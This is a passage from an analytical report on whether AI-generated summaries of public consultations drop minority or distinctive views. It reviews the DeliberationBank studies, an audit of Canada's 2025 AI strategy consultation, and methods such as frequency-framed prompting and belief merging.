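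An outlier on tariffs may therefore hold a very popular position for an unusual reason, so the group resembles the pharmacist more than the nine people who wanted a delay. If 1,000 people had replied to the hospital in the same proportions, 90 would have asked for a delay. Each would have had at least 20 close neighbours, so LOF would probably have treated them as ordinary. The ten replies about the cold store would have stood out because there were too few of them to fill one another's lists of neighbours.

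Unusual comments are not always useful. One outlier in the AI group was about using AI to ferment kombucha. The method also always flags 10% of the comments, even when hardly any are unusual.

With most models, the outliers scored lower than other people. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, or roughly a quarter to a third of a point on the five-point scale. Across all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036. The team also compared random groups of the same size as the outlier groups with everyone else. Those groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so neither chance nor the small size of the minority explains the outliers' lower scores.

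The overlap of less than 10% between the outliers and the self-described minority is a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. The published figures imply that about 110 people felt they were in the minority on tariffs, and about 18 of them were also among the 108 outliers. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 12 people by chance. People who wrote something unusual were therefore only slightly more likely to feel outnumbered, and a consultation that protects one of these groups may do little for the other.

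### Could the judge be producing the gap?

The comparison with random groups leaves one serious doubt, because DeliberationJudge might give hesitant, unclear or unusual comments low scores whatever the summary contains. A random group has the same mix of clear, vague, ordinary and odd comments as everyone else, but both minorities wrote differently. The researchers say that people who felt in the minority tended to write with less confidence or clarity. The outliers' comments were unusual by definition.

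The way the judge was trained makes this plausible. The raters had not contributed to the summaries, so a rater with an unusual opinion would often have found it missing and given a low rating. From many such cases, the judge could have learned that unusual opinions get low ratings, without learning to check whether the summary contains them. In the minority study, the team then used the judge to score people whose opinions the summarising model had read and could have included.

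A simple control would separate the two explanations. Suppose unusual opinions score 0.58 and common ones 0.62 against a real summary. A researcher could score the same opinions against a text that human readers have confirmed states every one of them. If the 0.04 gap remained, the judge would be causing it, and if it disappeared, the original summary would be the cause. Better still, the team could have asked the 1,000 people who wrote the opinions to rate the summaries. The paper reports neither check.

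The agreement between models is not conclusive, because all of them summarised the same opinions and the same judge assessed their summaries. A bias in the judge would affect every model's result.

The judge's scores stay close to the average when it is unsure, so they probably understate the difference between people whom a summary represents well and those it represents badly. An average gap can also conceal severe losses. A gap of 0.04 could mean either that every unusual opinion loses about a third of a point, or that eight in a hundred fall from 5 to 1 while the rest lose nothing. Officials could accept the first pattern, but in the second, some people's contributions would have disappeared from the summary.

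The summaries more likely than not favour common opinions over minority ones. The gap in representation appears under two definitions of a minority that pick out mostly different people, and it is much larger than the differences between random groups. Its true size is unknown, because all the figures depend on a judge that agrees only moderately with people.

### Does the order of the comments matter?

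The project's texts are inconsistent about whether a comment's position in the input affects its chances of being represented. The introduction lists sensitivity to input order among the findings, and Stanford's web page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* still shows an abstract that warns of it. However, the results section reports that the team did "not observe any meaningful order sensitivity", and an appendix describes the test. The reported result deserves more weight than the introduction's claim, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* still cited the project in September 2026 as evidence that order matters.

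*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that speaking order did affect summaries of European Parliament debates. It checked whether summaries kept the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in each speech and credited them to the right speaker. When models summarised a debate in one pass, all of them under-represented people who spoke in the middle of it. Summarising in stages reduced this problem and revealed a political difference. Summaries by Claude models in particular covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more completely than those by other groups.

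Both results could be right. Parliamentary speeches are much longer than the short opinions in DeliberationBank, which gives a model more opportunity to overlook the middle. The measures also differ. If a model always neglected the middle of its input, shuffling the comments would change whose comments were neglected, but the average score over all participants might barely change. Only a measure that follows individual contributions, as the parliamentary study's does, would show this. An official can guard against this by running the summary several times with the comments in different orders and looking for points that appear in only some of the summaries.

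### Evidence from other kinds of text

Several papers, including *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, cite the minority finding without retesting it. Other data support it less directly. Aghaebe and colleagues describe 2023 work which found that opinion summaries may suppress minority views even when the summaries are close in overall meaning to the source texts, so a check based on embeddings could miss the suppression.

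The more recent *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) tests a method that classifies the opinions, then gives the model a small selection with the same distribution as the whole. The resulting summaries reflected the diversity of opinions more accurately than those from a model given all the opinions, which tended to overemphasise the majority. The researchers worked partly with product reviews and did not ask the reviewers whether they felt represented. However, the comparison does not depend on DeliberationJudge, so a bias in that judge cannot explain the result.

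Rarity is not the only reason language models under-represent some views. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models on news articles from outlets with different political leanings and estimated how much of each summary leaned each way. The summaries under-represented centrist views even when the input was balanced and centrist articles were no rarer than the others. A summary of public comments might likewise under-represent a fairly large group whose position is moderate or hard to label.

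*DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark based on the comments that US agencies must invite before they make rules. Models write their own comments instead of summarising other people's, which is a different skill. In the real comments, industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, and no group raised every concern. The models did not reproduce this range. About 60% of their claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% drew on experience. These figures suggest that officials who asked a model what their summary might have missed would be unlikely to hear about the cold store, but they cannot show that a model would delete a pharmacist's warning from comments it had read.

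## What did Canada's AI-assisted consultation summaries leave out?

DeliberationBank's gaps in covering minority opinions came from text that people wrote for researchers. Canada's case allows a test on a real consultation, because the government published both the submissions and the summary that language models helped write. The summary probably lost much of what some of AI's harshest critics wrote about education and public trust, the two topics that an outside audit examined. The audit's original main claim, that the summaries covered the public's responses less well than six random responses would, has not held up.

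### How the government processed the responses

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, ran the consultation throughout October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations answered some or all of 26 questions on eight topics. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports. According to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, the consultation informed the national strategy that the government launched on 4 June 2026.

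ISED says it used SimpleSurvey, a survey program, to pick out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then used a system built inside the department, with models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to clean the responses and sort them into themes and subthemes. Officials checked the results at several stages and wanted the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. They drafted the report from the system's output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others directly.

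The department tried to find unusual views, and outside researchers suggested using the task force reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". But if the 90% target for correct filing applied to all 64,600 responses, the system could misfile 6,460 of them and still meet it. Unusual responses are probably the hardest to file. Even when responses are filed correctly, their themes may not reach the final text.

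The report also gives hardly any figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the submissions and found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. A keyword count doesn't show whether someone who wrote "ethical" was worried or hopeful, but readers of the official report had no way to see that the two themes were about equally common.

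BetaKit, a technology news site, asked the minister's office how the system had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but did not answer. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argues that the method would face severe scrutiny in peer review. The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit.

### Measuring the distance between a response and six sentences

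Mahajan (2026) reports the audit in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*. "Participatory provenance" means tracing what happens to each person's submission when it is summarised. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text and removed texts that were off topic, nearly identical to another or shorter than five words. That left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust, from 2,861 people. The audit also excluded 154 responses in French, so it cannot show how well the summaries represented French speakers.

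The official summary of each topic has six sentences, and the one on education is only 104 words long. Mahajan turned every response and every sentence into an embedding and gave each response a semantic coverage score:

coverage = the highest cosine similarity between the response and any of the six sentences

A response scores well if just one sentence in the summary is close to it, even if that sentence doesn't repeat the response's point. In the three-number embeddings used earlier for the hospital, the pharmacist's comment was (0, 3, 4). Suppose a summary has one sentence about the ward's cost, at (4, 3, 0), and one about managing the ward's closure carefully, at (0, 5, 0). The comment's similarity is 9/25 = 0.36 to the cost sentence and 15/25 = 0.6 to the closure sentence. Its coverage score is the higher of the two, 0.6, although neither sentence mentions the cold store.

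The audit also used the Wasserstein distance, which compares all the responses with all the sentences at once. If each response is a shovelful of sand and the six sentences are equal holes that together hold all of it, the distance reflects the least work needed to fill the holes, where moving sand further takes more work. Suppose 90% of responses make one point, 10% make another, and the summary gives three sentences to each. Every response has a sentence nearby, so coverage is high. But half of the sand must end up in the holes near the smaller pile, so 40% of it has to be moved there from the larger one. A summary therefore scores better when it gives each point space in proportion to the number of responses making it, and worse when it gives a minority extra room.

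### Some critics of AI scored very low

A program sorted the responses into nine clusters on education and seven on trust, and GPT-4o mini read ten typical responses from each cluster and gave it a name. Mahajan counted a response as "excluded" if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average for its topic. By this rule, the summaries excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust.

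We can learn very little from those totals. In any normal distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the rule would flag roughly that many people even if the summary were excellent. The differences between clusters are more informative, because the rule doesn't determine which clusters the low scores fall in.

| Topic | Cluster | Responses | Mean coverage | Excluded |
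|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 0.325 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 0.401 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 0.422 | 34.5% |
| Education | AI integration in education | 357 | 0.573 | 0.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.576 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.705 | 0.0% |
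| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

The two clusters with the lowest coverage each make up about 7% of the responses on their topic. Both are critical of AI or of the people in charge of it, and Mahajan concludes that the summaries disproportionately leave out dissenters.

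The pattern broadly holds, but it has exceptions. The summary of education excluded only about two of the 304 people in the cluster named for its scepticism. On trust, a sceptical cluster of 415 responses had at most ten exclusions, judging from the totals. People other than critics also received low scores. Half of the cluster on transparency and regulation scored below the cutoff, even though the official summary of that topic opens with transparency and then covers certification standards and audits.

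A fairer estimate pools all the clusters whose names suggest criticism, including the well-covered ones. By this estimate, about 34% of critical responses on education and 30% of those on trust count as excluded, compared with about 8% of the other responses on each topic. The gap is much smaller than the 88.1% figure suggests, but still large.

The clusters kept their order when Mahajan changed the threshold, and the broad pattern held with two fewer or two more clusters and with two other embedding models. Results for individual responses were less stable. The models agreed on whether a response was excluded in 86 to 91% of cases, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because most responses are not excluded. If two models each flag 16% of responses and agree on 86% of the total, each misses more than four in ten of the responses the other flags. The audit is therefore better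 evidence about groups than about any one person's submission.

### Checking the scores against the text

A high coverage score does not always mean that a summary expressed someone's view. On education, the sceptical cluster averaged 0.576 and the cluster on integrating AI into education averaged 0.573. The summary's call for "integrating AI education across K–12 and post-secondary curricula" is close in subject to both clusters but hardly states the sceptics' position. The summary may therefore have left out the views of some sceptics with high scores as well.

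A low coverage score can also mislead, by suggesting that a summary left out a view when it only generalised it. Mahajan gives the example of a person who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions concerns about job displacement includes this view in general terms, but the two texts may not be very similar. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

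The six sentences on education give some support to the finding about critics. Respondents in the cluster that criticised educational technology worried about data exploitation, corporate control of the technology and the loss of traditional teaching. None of these concerns appears in the summary. It lists job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency", but only as reasons for "human-centred education". Nothing in the passage shows that some respondents rejected the idea of using AI in schools.

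The omission of distrust is less clear. The last of the six sentences reports that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation, but it leaves out the distrust cluster's more basic doubt about whether anyone could hold technology companies to account. Another part of the report, which the audit did not cover, states that stakeholders were divided between optimism and scepticism.

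ISED's web page on the consultation condenses the report further and omits more of the criticism. Its three themes on education contain no concerns. On trust, it lists risks such as bias and job loss but drops the sentence about scepticism. People who read only the web page therefore get a more favourable picture of public opinion than those who read the report.

### The comparison with random participants

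The audit's first version, from April 2026, made a more striking claim using a random-participant baseline. To calculate the baseline, Mahajan drew six participants' responses at random, treated them as a summary and measured how well they covered everyone else's, repeating this 2,000 times.

| Topic | Official summary's mean coverage | Random participants' mean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.514 | 0.565 |
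| Trust | 0.533 | 0.579 |

On both topics, the official summary was about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the random results were normally distributed. The Wasserstein distances gave weaker evidence in the same direction, with gaps of 1.6 standard deviations on education and 0.8 on trust. A gap of 0.8 could easily occur by chance.

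The comparison favoured the random texts, partly because each one combined a person's answers to up to three questions, so it could be much longer than a summary sentence and cover more subjects. Participants may also write like one another, using phrases such as "I think" that an official report would not, and embeddings can pick up these similarities in style. Mahajan describes rewriting the summary to remove differences in style, but the main results include no figure for that version.

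The revised abstract of Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* reverses the original result. When the random text was exactly as long as the official summaries, the summaries had higher mean coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The summaries probably scored lower originally because the random responses were longer. Low coverage was still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and oversight.

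The revised version also tests whether a text of the same length could do better. Mahajan selected extracts from one part of the submissions and measured how well they covered the rest. The extracts scored higher than the official summaries, both on average and for the worst-covered responses, so lack of space cannot fully explain the summaries' low scores. But Mahajan chose the extracts to do well on this kind of measure, and they may have scored higher partly because participants write in a similar style. An official might also find a set of quotations less useful than a summary.

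Another argument in the first version is weaker. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary also appeared in the submissions, but only 13% of the participants' key phrases appeared in the summary. For the trust summary, the figures were 83% and 18%. Mahajan calls this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression, but any short, accurate summary of thousands of texts will show it. If a hundred replies contain 200 different phrases and a summary repeats five of them and adds none, all of its phrases come from the replies, but 97.5% of the replies' phrases are missing. The figures confirm that the summaries are short, but they don't show that anyone selected the content unfairly.

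### Which kinds of writing scored low

Mahajan also tested whether four traits of a response affected its coverage. A response was "short" if it was in the bottom fifth by word count, and "isolated" if it was among the 40% furthest from the centre of its cluster. It was "assertive" if it had an above-median share of words like "must" and "essential", and "hedged" if it had an above-median share of words like "perhaps" and "might".

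Short and long responses may differ in other ways, so comparing them directly could mislead. Mahajan therefore used augmented inverse propensity weighting, which combines two statistical models. One estimates how likely a response is to have a trait, such as being short, given its other features, so the method can give more weight to types of response that are rare in their group. The other predicts the response's coverage with and without the trait. The combined estimate is sound if at least one model is correct and the data include everything that affects both the trait and the coverage.

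| Trait | Effect on coverage, education | Effect on coverage, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Isolated | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| Assertive | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| Hedged | +0.003 | +0.014 |

These effects are small. On trust, mean coverage differed by 0.34 between the worst- and best-covered clusters in the earlier table, about nine times the penalty for a short response. According to the paper's discussion, direct language also lowers a person's coverage, but the paper's estimates show the opposite.

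The estimates also have a technical problem. Mahajan adjusted for features that include word count and isolation themselves, so the estimate for "isolated" largely compares responses that are about equally isolated. This may be why it is so close to zero. A separate regression, which treated each trait as a matter of degree, showed a much stronger link between isolation and lower coverage. A one-standard-deviation increase in isolation was associated with a drop in coverage of 0.083 on education and 0.070 on trust, larger drops than for any other trait.

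Part of the link between isolation and coverage comes from the method, which calculates them from the same embeddings. A response that is far from the others in its cluster will often be far from the summary's sentences too. Mahajan calls the effects "structural rather than strictly causal", because education, expertise and command of English could influence both how people write and how well a summary covers their responses.

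Of the 2,392 people who responded on both topics, 154 were excluded on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that the way some people write puts them at a disadvantage whatever the subject. But people who reject AI in schools are also likely to distrust the companies that make it, so their opinions could also explain the result.

### Were the models responsible?

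Officials reviewed the models' output and edited the report, so the data cannot support Mahajan's conclusion that the gaps come from a structural property of summarisation by language models. A model may have dropped the critics' arguments, or an official may have cut them from the draft. Finding out would require the models' unedited drafts. A summary of the same submissions written entirely by people would also help, because people limited to a hundred words might have left out the same things.

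Some critics' views may be missing from the summaries because they never responded to the consultation. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Human rights groups objected to the 30-day limit and to what they saw as the task force's slant towards industry, and their open letter led to a rival consultation. An audit that compares a summary only with the submissions the government received would miss the views of people who did not respond.

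The 32 expert reports went through the same process and are closer to specialised contributions than most of the public's responses. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Geist (2026) compared the reports with the government's summary and found that the summary had softened the experts' advice. Some experts argued that grants had become counterproductive because they shield companies from market discipline, and that the government should buy from these companies instead. The summary recommends better procurement but also lists grants among the useful forms of investment, without mentioning any objections. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. The summary reports "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined rules.

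Geist overstates the case in places. For example, he writes that the summary leaves out the experts' complaints about slow procurement, but it mentions bureaucratic obstacles and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". His comparison also relied on AI. He had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the same 32 reports and asked them for the main themes and areas of disagreement, so it is not surprising that their summaries contained more disagreement than the government's. The chatbots could evidently find the disputes when asked, which makes it less likely that the government's summary omitted them because language models cannot detect disagreement.

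## Why do distinctive contributions disappear, and can direct summarisation be made to keep them?

Language models can find disagreements when asked, so their summaries probably lose distinctive contributions for other reasons. The two with the most experimental support are that short summaries have little room for technical detail and that models are poor at telling which points are rare. Counting opinions before writing can help a minority like the nine people who wanted the hospital to delay, but it does little for a fact that only the pharmacist reported.

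### Five ways to lose a comment

| Possible cause | What could happen in the hospital summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A length limit forces choices | Two sentences have room for the majority, its reason and the opposition, but not for the cold store | Experiments on single documents |
| Repeated points look important | Seventy replies mention cost and one mentions the cold store, so the model writes about cost | Experiments on a related task |
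| The instructions ask for agreement | A delay would divide people, so the request becomes "manage any change carefully" | Inferred |
| The model uses a long input unevenly | The model overlooks the pharmacist's reply in the middle of the pile, or miscounts the nine | Experiments, mostly on other tasks |
| The model falls back on what it would have written anyway | Cost and careful management are stock themes in writing about closures, and cold stores are not | Inferred from other tasks |

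The effect of length is the easiest to test. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which claims survived. In 200 abstracts of medical trials, the study's subject and the condition being treated appeared even in the 10-word summaries. Technical details such as study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A cold store for certain medicines is a similar kind of detail, and the hospital summary has 29 words. But lack of space is not the whole explanation, since Mahajan's extracts covered the Canadian responses better than official summaries of the same length.

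The same experiment does not rule out repetition as a cause. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, and the summaries of those abstracts covered them consistently. But the models processed one abstract at a time, so the rarity of adverse effects across the collection could not affect the summaries. When a model summarises a consultation, the same complaint about cost can appear seventy times in its input.

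Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2025), in *The Rarity Blind Spot*, tested whether models detect such differences in frequency. They built sets of 10, 20 or 40 artificial CVs or news summaries, decided how many documents would contain each feature, and asked ten models to list the rare features. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the rare features that it finds. When "rare" meant appearing in at most a fifth of the documents, the best models scored above 85% with 10 documents, but most fell below 60% with 40. In the hardest setting, 75.9% of the features that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed as rare were in fact common. Reasoning before answering raised the same model's average score on CVs across several settings from 20% to 85%.

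The pharmacist's comment may be easier to recognise as rare than the request for a delay. With 40 documents, models generally did better when "rare" meant one document than when it meant up to eight. However, every repeated feature in the test was worded identically, whereas nine people who want a delay will each word it differently. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their task was to find rare points, not to summarise. An experimenter could test the effect of repetition directly by copying the pharmacist's comment into five replies, then twenty, and recording when the summary starts to mention it.

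### Agreement, long inputs and habit

Only reasoning supports the claim that telling a model to find agreement makes it drop distinctive contributions. If a text has to be acceptable to everyone, it can contain only what nobody would reject, and people who want the ward closed now would reject a delay. Aghaebe and colleagues write that models average disagreement away, but their experiments do not compare a request for common ground with a request to describe the dispute. A proper test would give one model the same comments and length limit under both requests. Instructions to find agreement also cannot explain the minority gap in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, because the models there were told only to write an overall summary.

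Uneven use of long inputs covers two problems. One is that the order of the inputs can affect the summary, though the effect seems small for news. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three articles on abortion, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders. On a measure that compares embeddings of the words, the summaries were 0.02 to 0.04 closer to whichever article came first. Order had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual support. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reordering the articles typically changed scores for shared wording by less than 0.02.

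Newer models are also good at finding an answer wherever it appears in the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points with position, compared with 6.8 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. But the question told the model what to look for, and a model summarising group input gets no question pointing it to a distinctive contribution, such as one about a cold store.

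When models overlook comments, a point made in only one comment is much more likely to be lost than a point made in several. Suppose a model misses each comment with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. It would miss the pharmacist's reply 30% of the time, but it would miss all nine requests for a delay only about once in 50,000 summaries (0.3⁹).

Counting is the other problem, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) gave models long collections of short texts and asked questions such as how many belonged to each category. Most models scored below 50% when the input reached 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words. Giving four of the models the correct category for every text raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and adding up the relevant items. The hospital's hundred replies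 would be far shorter than that input, but Canada's 64,600 responses would exceed it even at two words each. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest, and current ones may count better.

The last suspected cause is that a model may fill its summary with what people usually write on a subject. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that when a model summarised the same document five times, it mostly chose the same claims. Models therefore seem to prioritise content consistently, and running one again might well omit the same detail. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) tested 13 older models on news, tweets and reviews. Most of them tended to over-represent particular ideologies, stances or sentiments, which suggests that the bias comes from the models as well as the source texts.

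*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared opinions simulated by models with a 2020 national survey of Americans, and found that the models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within each social group. This evidence is less direct, because these models were given only descriptions of people, whereas a summarising model has their actual comments. To test whether a summary reflects the model's habits, a researcher could change the hospital replies so that the seventy want closure because the building floods. If the summary still gave cost as the reason, that reason could not have come from the replies.

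### Making the model count before it writes

If models misjudge how common opinions are, one remedy is to make them count first. Huang and colleagues' REFER ("frequency framed prompting") does this. For eight product reviews, the prompt tells the model to count the positive and negative ones, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from the psychological finding that people make fewer mistakes with "20 out of 100" than with an abstract probability.

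The researchers tested REFER on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were split evenly between two sides, and the rest were split 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They tried the counting instruction alone and combined with a request to be fair, an "unbiased person" role, an instruction to think step by step, or a team of agents. They compared each version with the same prompt without the counting instruction.

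The table shows the changes in second-order fairness for the reviews with a 75 to 25 split. Second-order fairness measures how unevenly a summary's unfairness falls on the two sides.

| Version of REFER | Four larger models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting instruction alone | 1 to 3% worse | 9 to 10% worse |
| With a request to be fair | 4 to 8% better | 1 to 2% better |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 5 to 9% better | 5 to 9% worse |
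| Team of agents | 2 to 7% better | 4 to 5% better |

Counting therefore helped only when combined with something else. A model may need a push to count at all. In one example with the step-by-step prompt, the larger Llama model began by reporting that four of eight reviews were positive and four negative, while the 8B model skipped the count and wrote that reviews were mixed. The gains were also modest. An improvement of 9% lowers the unevenness score from about 0.12 to about 0.11. On tweets with a 75 to 25 split, the step-by-step version improved the score by 2 to 7%. The share of summaries with some unfairness hardly changed, particularly for tweets.

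The multi-agent version divides the work among four roles. A summariser counts the opinions and writes a draft, and a second agent counts them independently. A judge then compares the draft with the second count and lists the discrepancies, and an editor revises the text. Despite the feedback and revision, this is still direct summarisation as defined here, because no participant sees the draft and no agent represents a participant.

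The 2 to 7% gain in the table comes only from telling the summariser to count. The comparison team also had a counter, a judge and an editor, and differed only in that instruction. Without it, the team's average score on reviews was almost the same as a single plain prompt's for all four larger models (for GPT-4o, 6.55 against 6.52, where lower is fairer). Having one agent check another's work therefore added almost nothing to fairness on this measure.

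Summaries were fairest when the researchers gave the model the true counts. Nobody has those counts in a real consultation, but a program can approximate them by asking a model to label each comment separately and adding up the labels with ordinary code. The model then doesn't have to keep count across thousands of comments. Bertsch and colleagues note that such a system could in theory solve the artificial half of their test.

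REFER also requires someone to name the categories in advance, a weakness it shares with the measures used to test it. Adding "wants a delay" to the categories "for" and "against" would keep the view of the nine in the summary, but no official would think to add "knows about the cold store".

### Merging beliefs before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues use a mathematical rule, not the model that writes the summary, to weigh opinions. In their pipeline, one model reads each film review and records whether it is positive or negative about up to seven fixed aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. The rule merges these records into one description of the film. A language model then turns each merged judgement into a sentence and combines the sentences into a short summary.

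The merging rule considers every possible description of the film, meaning every combination of positive and negative judgements on the seven aspects. For each one, it calculates

total disagreement = sum, over all critics, of the number of aspects on which the critic disagrees with the description

and keeps the description with the lowest total. If several descriptions tie, it averages them.

The researchers tested this on 914 films with about 94 short reviews each. The comparison methods included Fusion-of-N, which gave a model all the reviews and told it to capture the full range of opinions, and QA prompting, which had the model answer questions about the reviews before summarising them. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several qualities, including how clearly they expressed disagreements between reviewers ("contrast preservation").

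| Model writing the summary | Fusion-of-N | QA prompting | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | not reported | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |

Belief merging made the results much more consistent and greatly improved those of the Llama models, which sometimes responded to the Fusion-of-N prompt with computer code instead of a summary. More capable models benefited little or not at all, and GPT-5 did clearly worse with it. The Qwen models' results also differed widely between the two prompting methods, which shows how much a summary depends on the way the model is prompted.

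The scores probably overstate how much disagreement belief merging preserves. Suppose 50 critics like a film's plot and 44 dislike it. A positive judgement disagrees with 44 critics and a negative one with 50, so the rule keeps the positive one. The rule treats each aspect of the film separately in this way, so it is a majority vote on each one unless there is a tie, although the paper presents it as an alternative to majority voting. The writing model then receives the same instruction whether critics liked the plot by 50 to 44 or by 94 to 0.

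A merged summary can preserve a contrast only between aspects. For the film *The Words*, one merged summary praises the performances and visuals and criticises the plot and pacing, but does not mention that any critics disagreed. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for this kind of contrast. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and judged that belief merging suppressed fewer minority views. Their judgement is hard to reconcile with the rule, except where a weak model had failed to produce a usable summary or had left out whole aspects.

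In the hospital case, 20 people would disagree with a judgement in favour of closure and 70 with a judgement against it, so the rule would select closure and the summary would leave out the 20. This results from the choice of rule, and a pipeline could easily pass on "70 for, 20 against, 9 for a delay" instead of a single verdict. Separating the extraction of opinions from the writing is useful, because officials can inspect a table of the extracted opinions before a model turns it into prose.

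### Other improvements to a single pass

Some methods change what the model reads. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* selects opinions proportionally, which also reduces the amount of text to process, but this protects the twenty opponents better than the pharmacist. A selection of 20 replies in the hospital's proportions would include 14 supporters of closure, 4 opponents and about 2 people who wanted a delay. The pharmacist's proportional share would be only a fifth of a place.

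Other researchers change the model. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the better one. They created pairs of summaries by altering the sets of documents being summarised, and adjusted each pair's weight during training to correct imbalances that appear only across many summaries. Their method, FairPO, produced fairer summaries than strong alternatives without losing quality. But it trains for fairness between groups with known labels, so it does little to protect a comment that fits no label.

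For a comment like the pharmacist's, the most promising method is to check rare points one by one. Maekawa and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each feature it had listed as rare with all the documents. This raised F1 by 65% relative to the original score. About 70% of the remaining features were truly rare, compared with 22% before. The check takes a lot of computation because the model has to go through the whole collection again for every candidate. It can also only remove false candidates, so it will not bring back the cold store if the first list missed it.

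A consultation team could combine these methods by counting the common positions with code, listing the rare points separately, checking each one, and making the summary long enough to include them.

### When one comment is enough

Even with perfect counts, a summariser short of space could reasonably leave out the pharmacist's point, because only 1% of people raised it. To keep the cold store in the summary, a model has to judge that it matters to the decision, and models' judgement of importance is doubtful. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, what models kept in their summaries only weakly matched what experts rated as important. The models' own ratings of importance did not reliably predict what they would keep, either.

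Counts of rare points are also the least reliable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows why for harmful posts online. Suppose 10 of 10,000 comments mention a cold store, and a model labels 90% of those correctly but also wrongly labels 0.1% of the others. It would find 9 real mentions and add about 10 false ones, for a total of about 19, nearly twice the true number. More than half of the comments counted would not mention a cold store. The same rate of false labels would hardly affect the count for a view held by thousands.

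Extraction can also distort common views before anything is counted. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested how three fairly small models labelled the stance of tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. One model labelled only 27.9% as opposed and the other two 43.9%, because they labelled many strong statements as neutral. Changing the instructions did not remove the problem. The researchers limit this finding to one set of tweets, and larger models may do better. But if a program undercounted the hospital's twenty opponents by the same proportion as the worst of the three, it would count about eight, and REFER or belief merging would repeat the error.

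Iterative deliberation could help with these weaknesses, because a pharmacist who sees the draft can point out what is missing even if no one has counted or classified it. But a study that compares deliberation with a one-line request for a summary would not show whether any gains came from deliberation or from counting, more space or extra computation. A fair baseline would use the same model and word limit, and a similar number of model calls. It would label comments one at a time, add up the labels with code, check a list of rare points and tell the model to report disagreements.

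## Does letting people criticise a draft bring minority views back?

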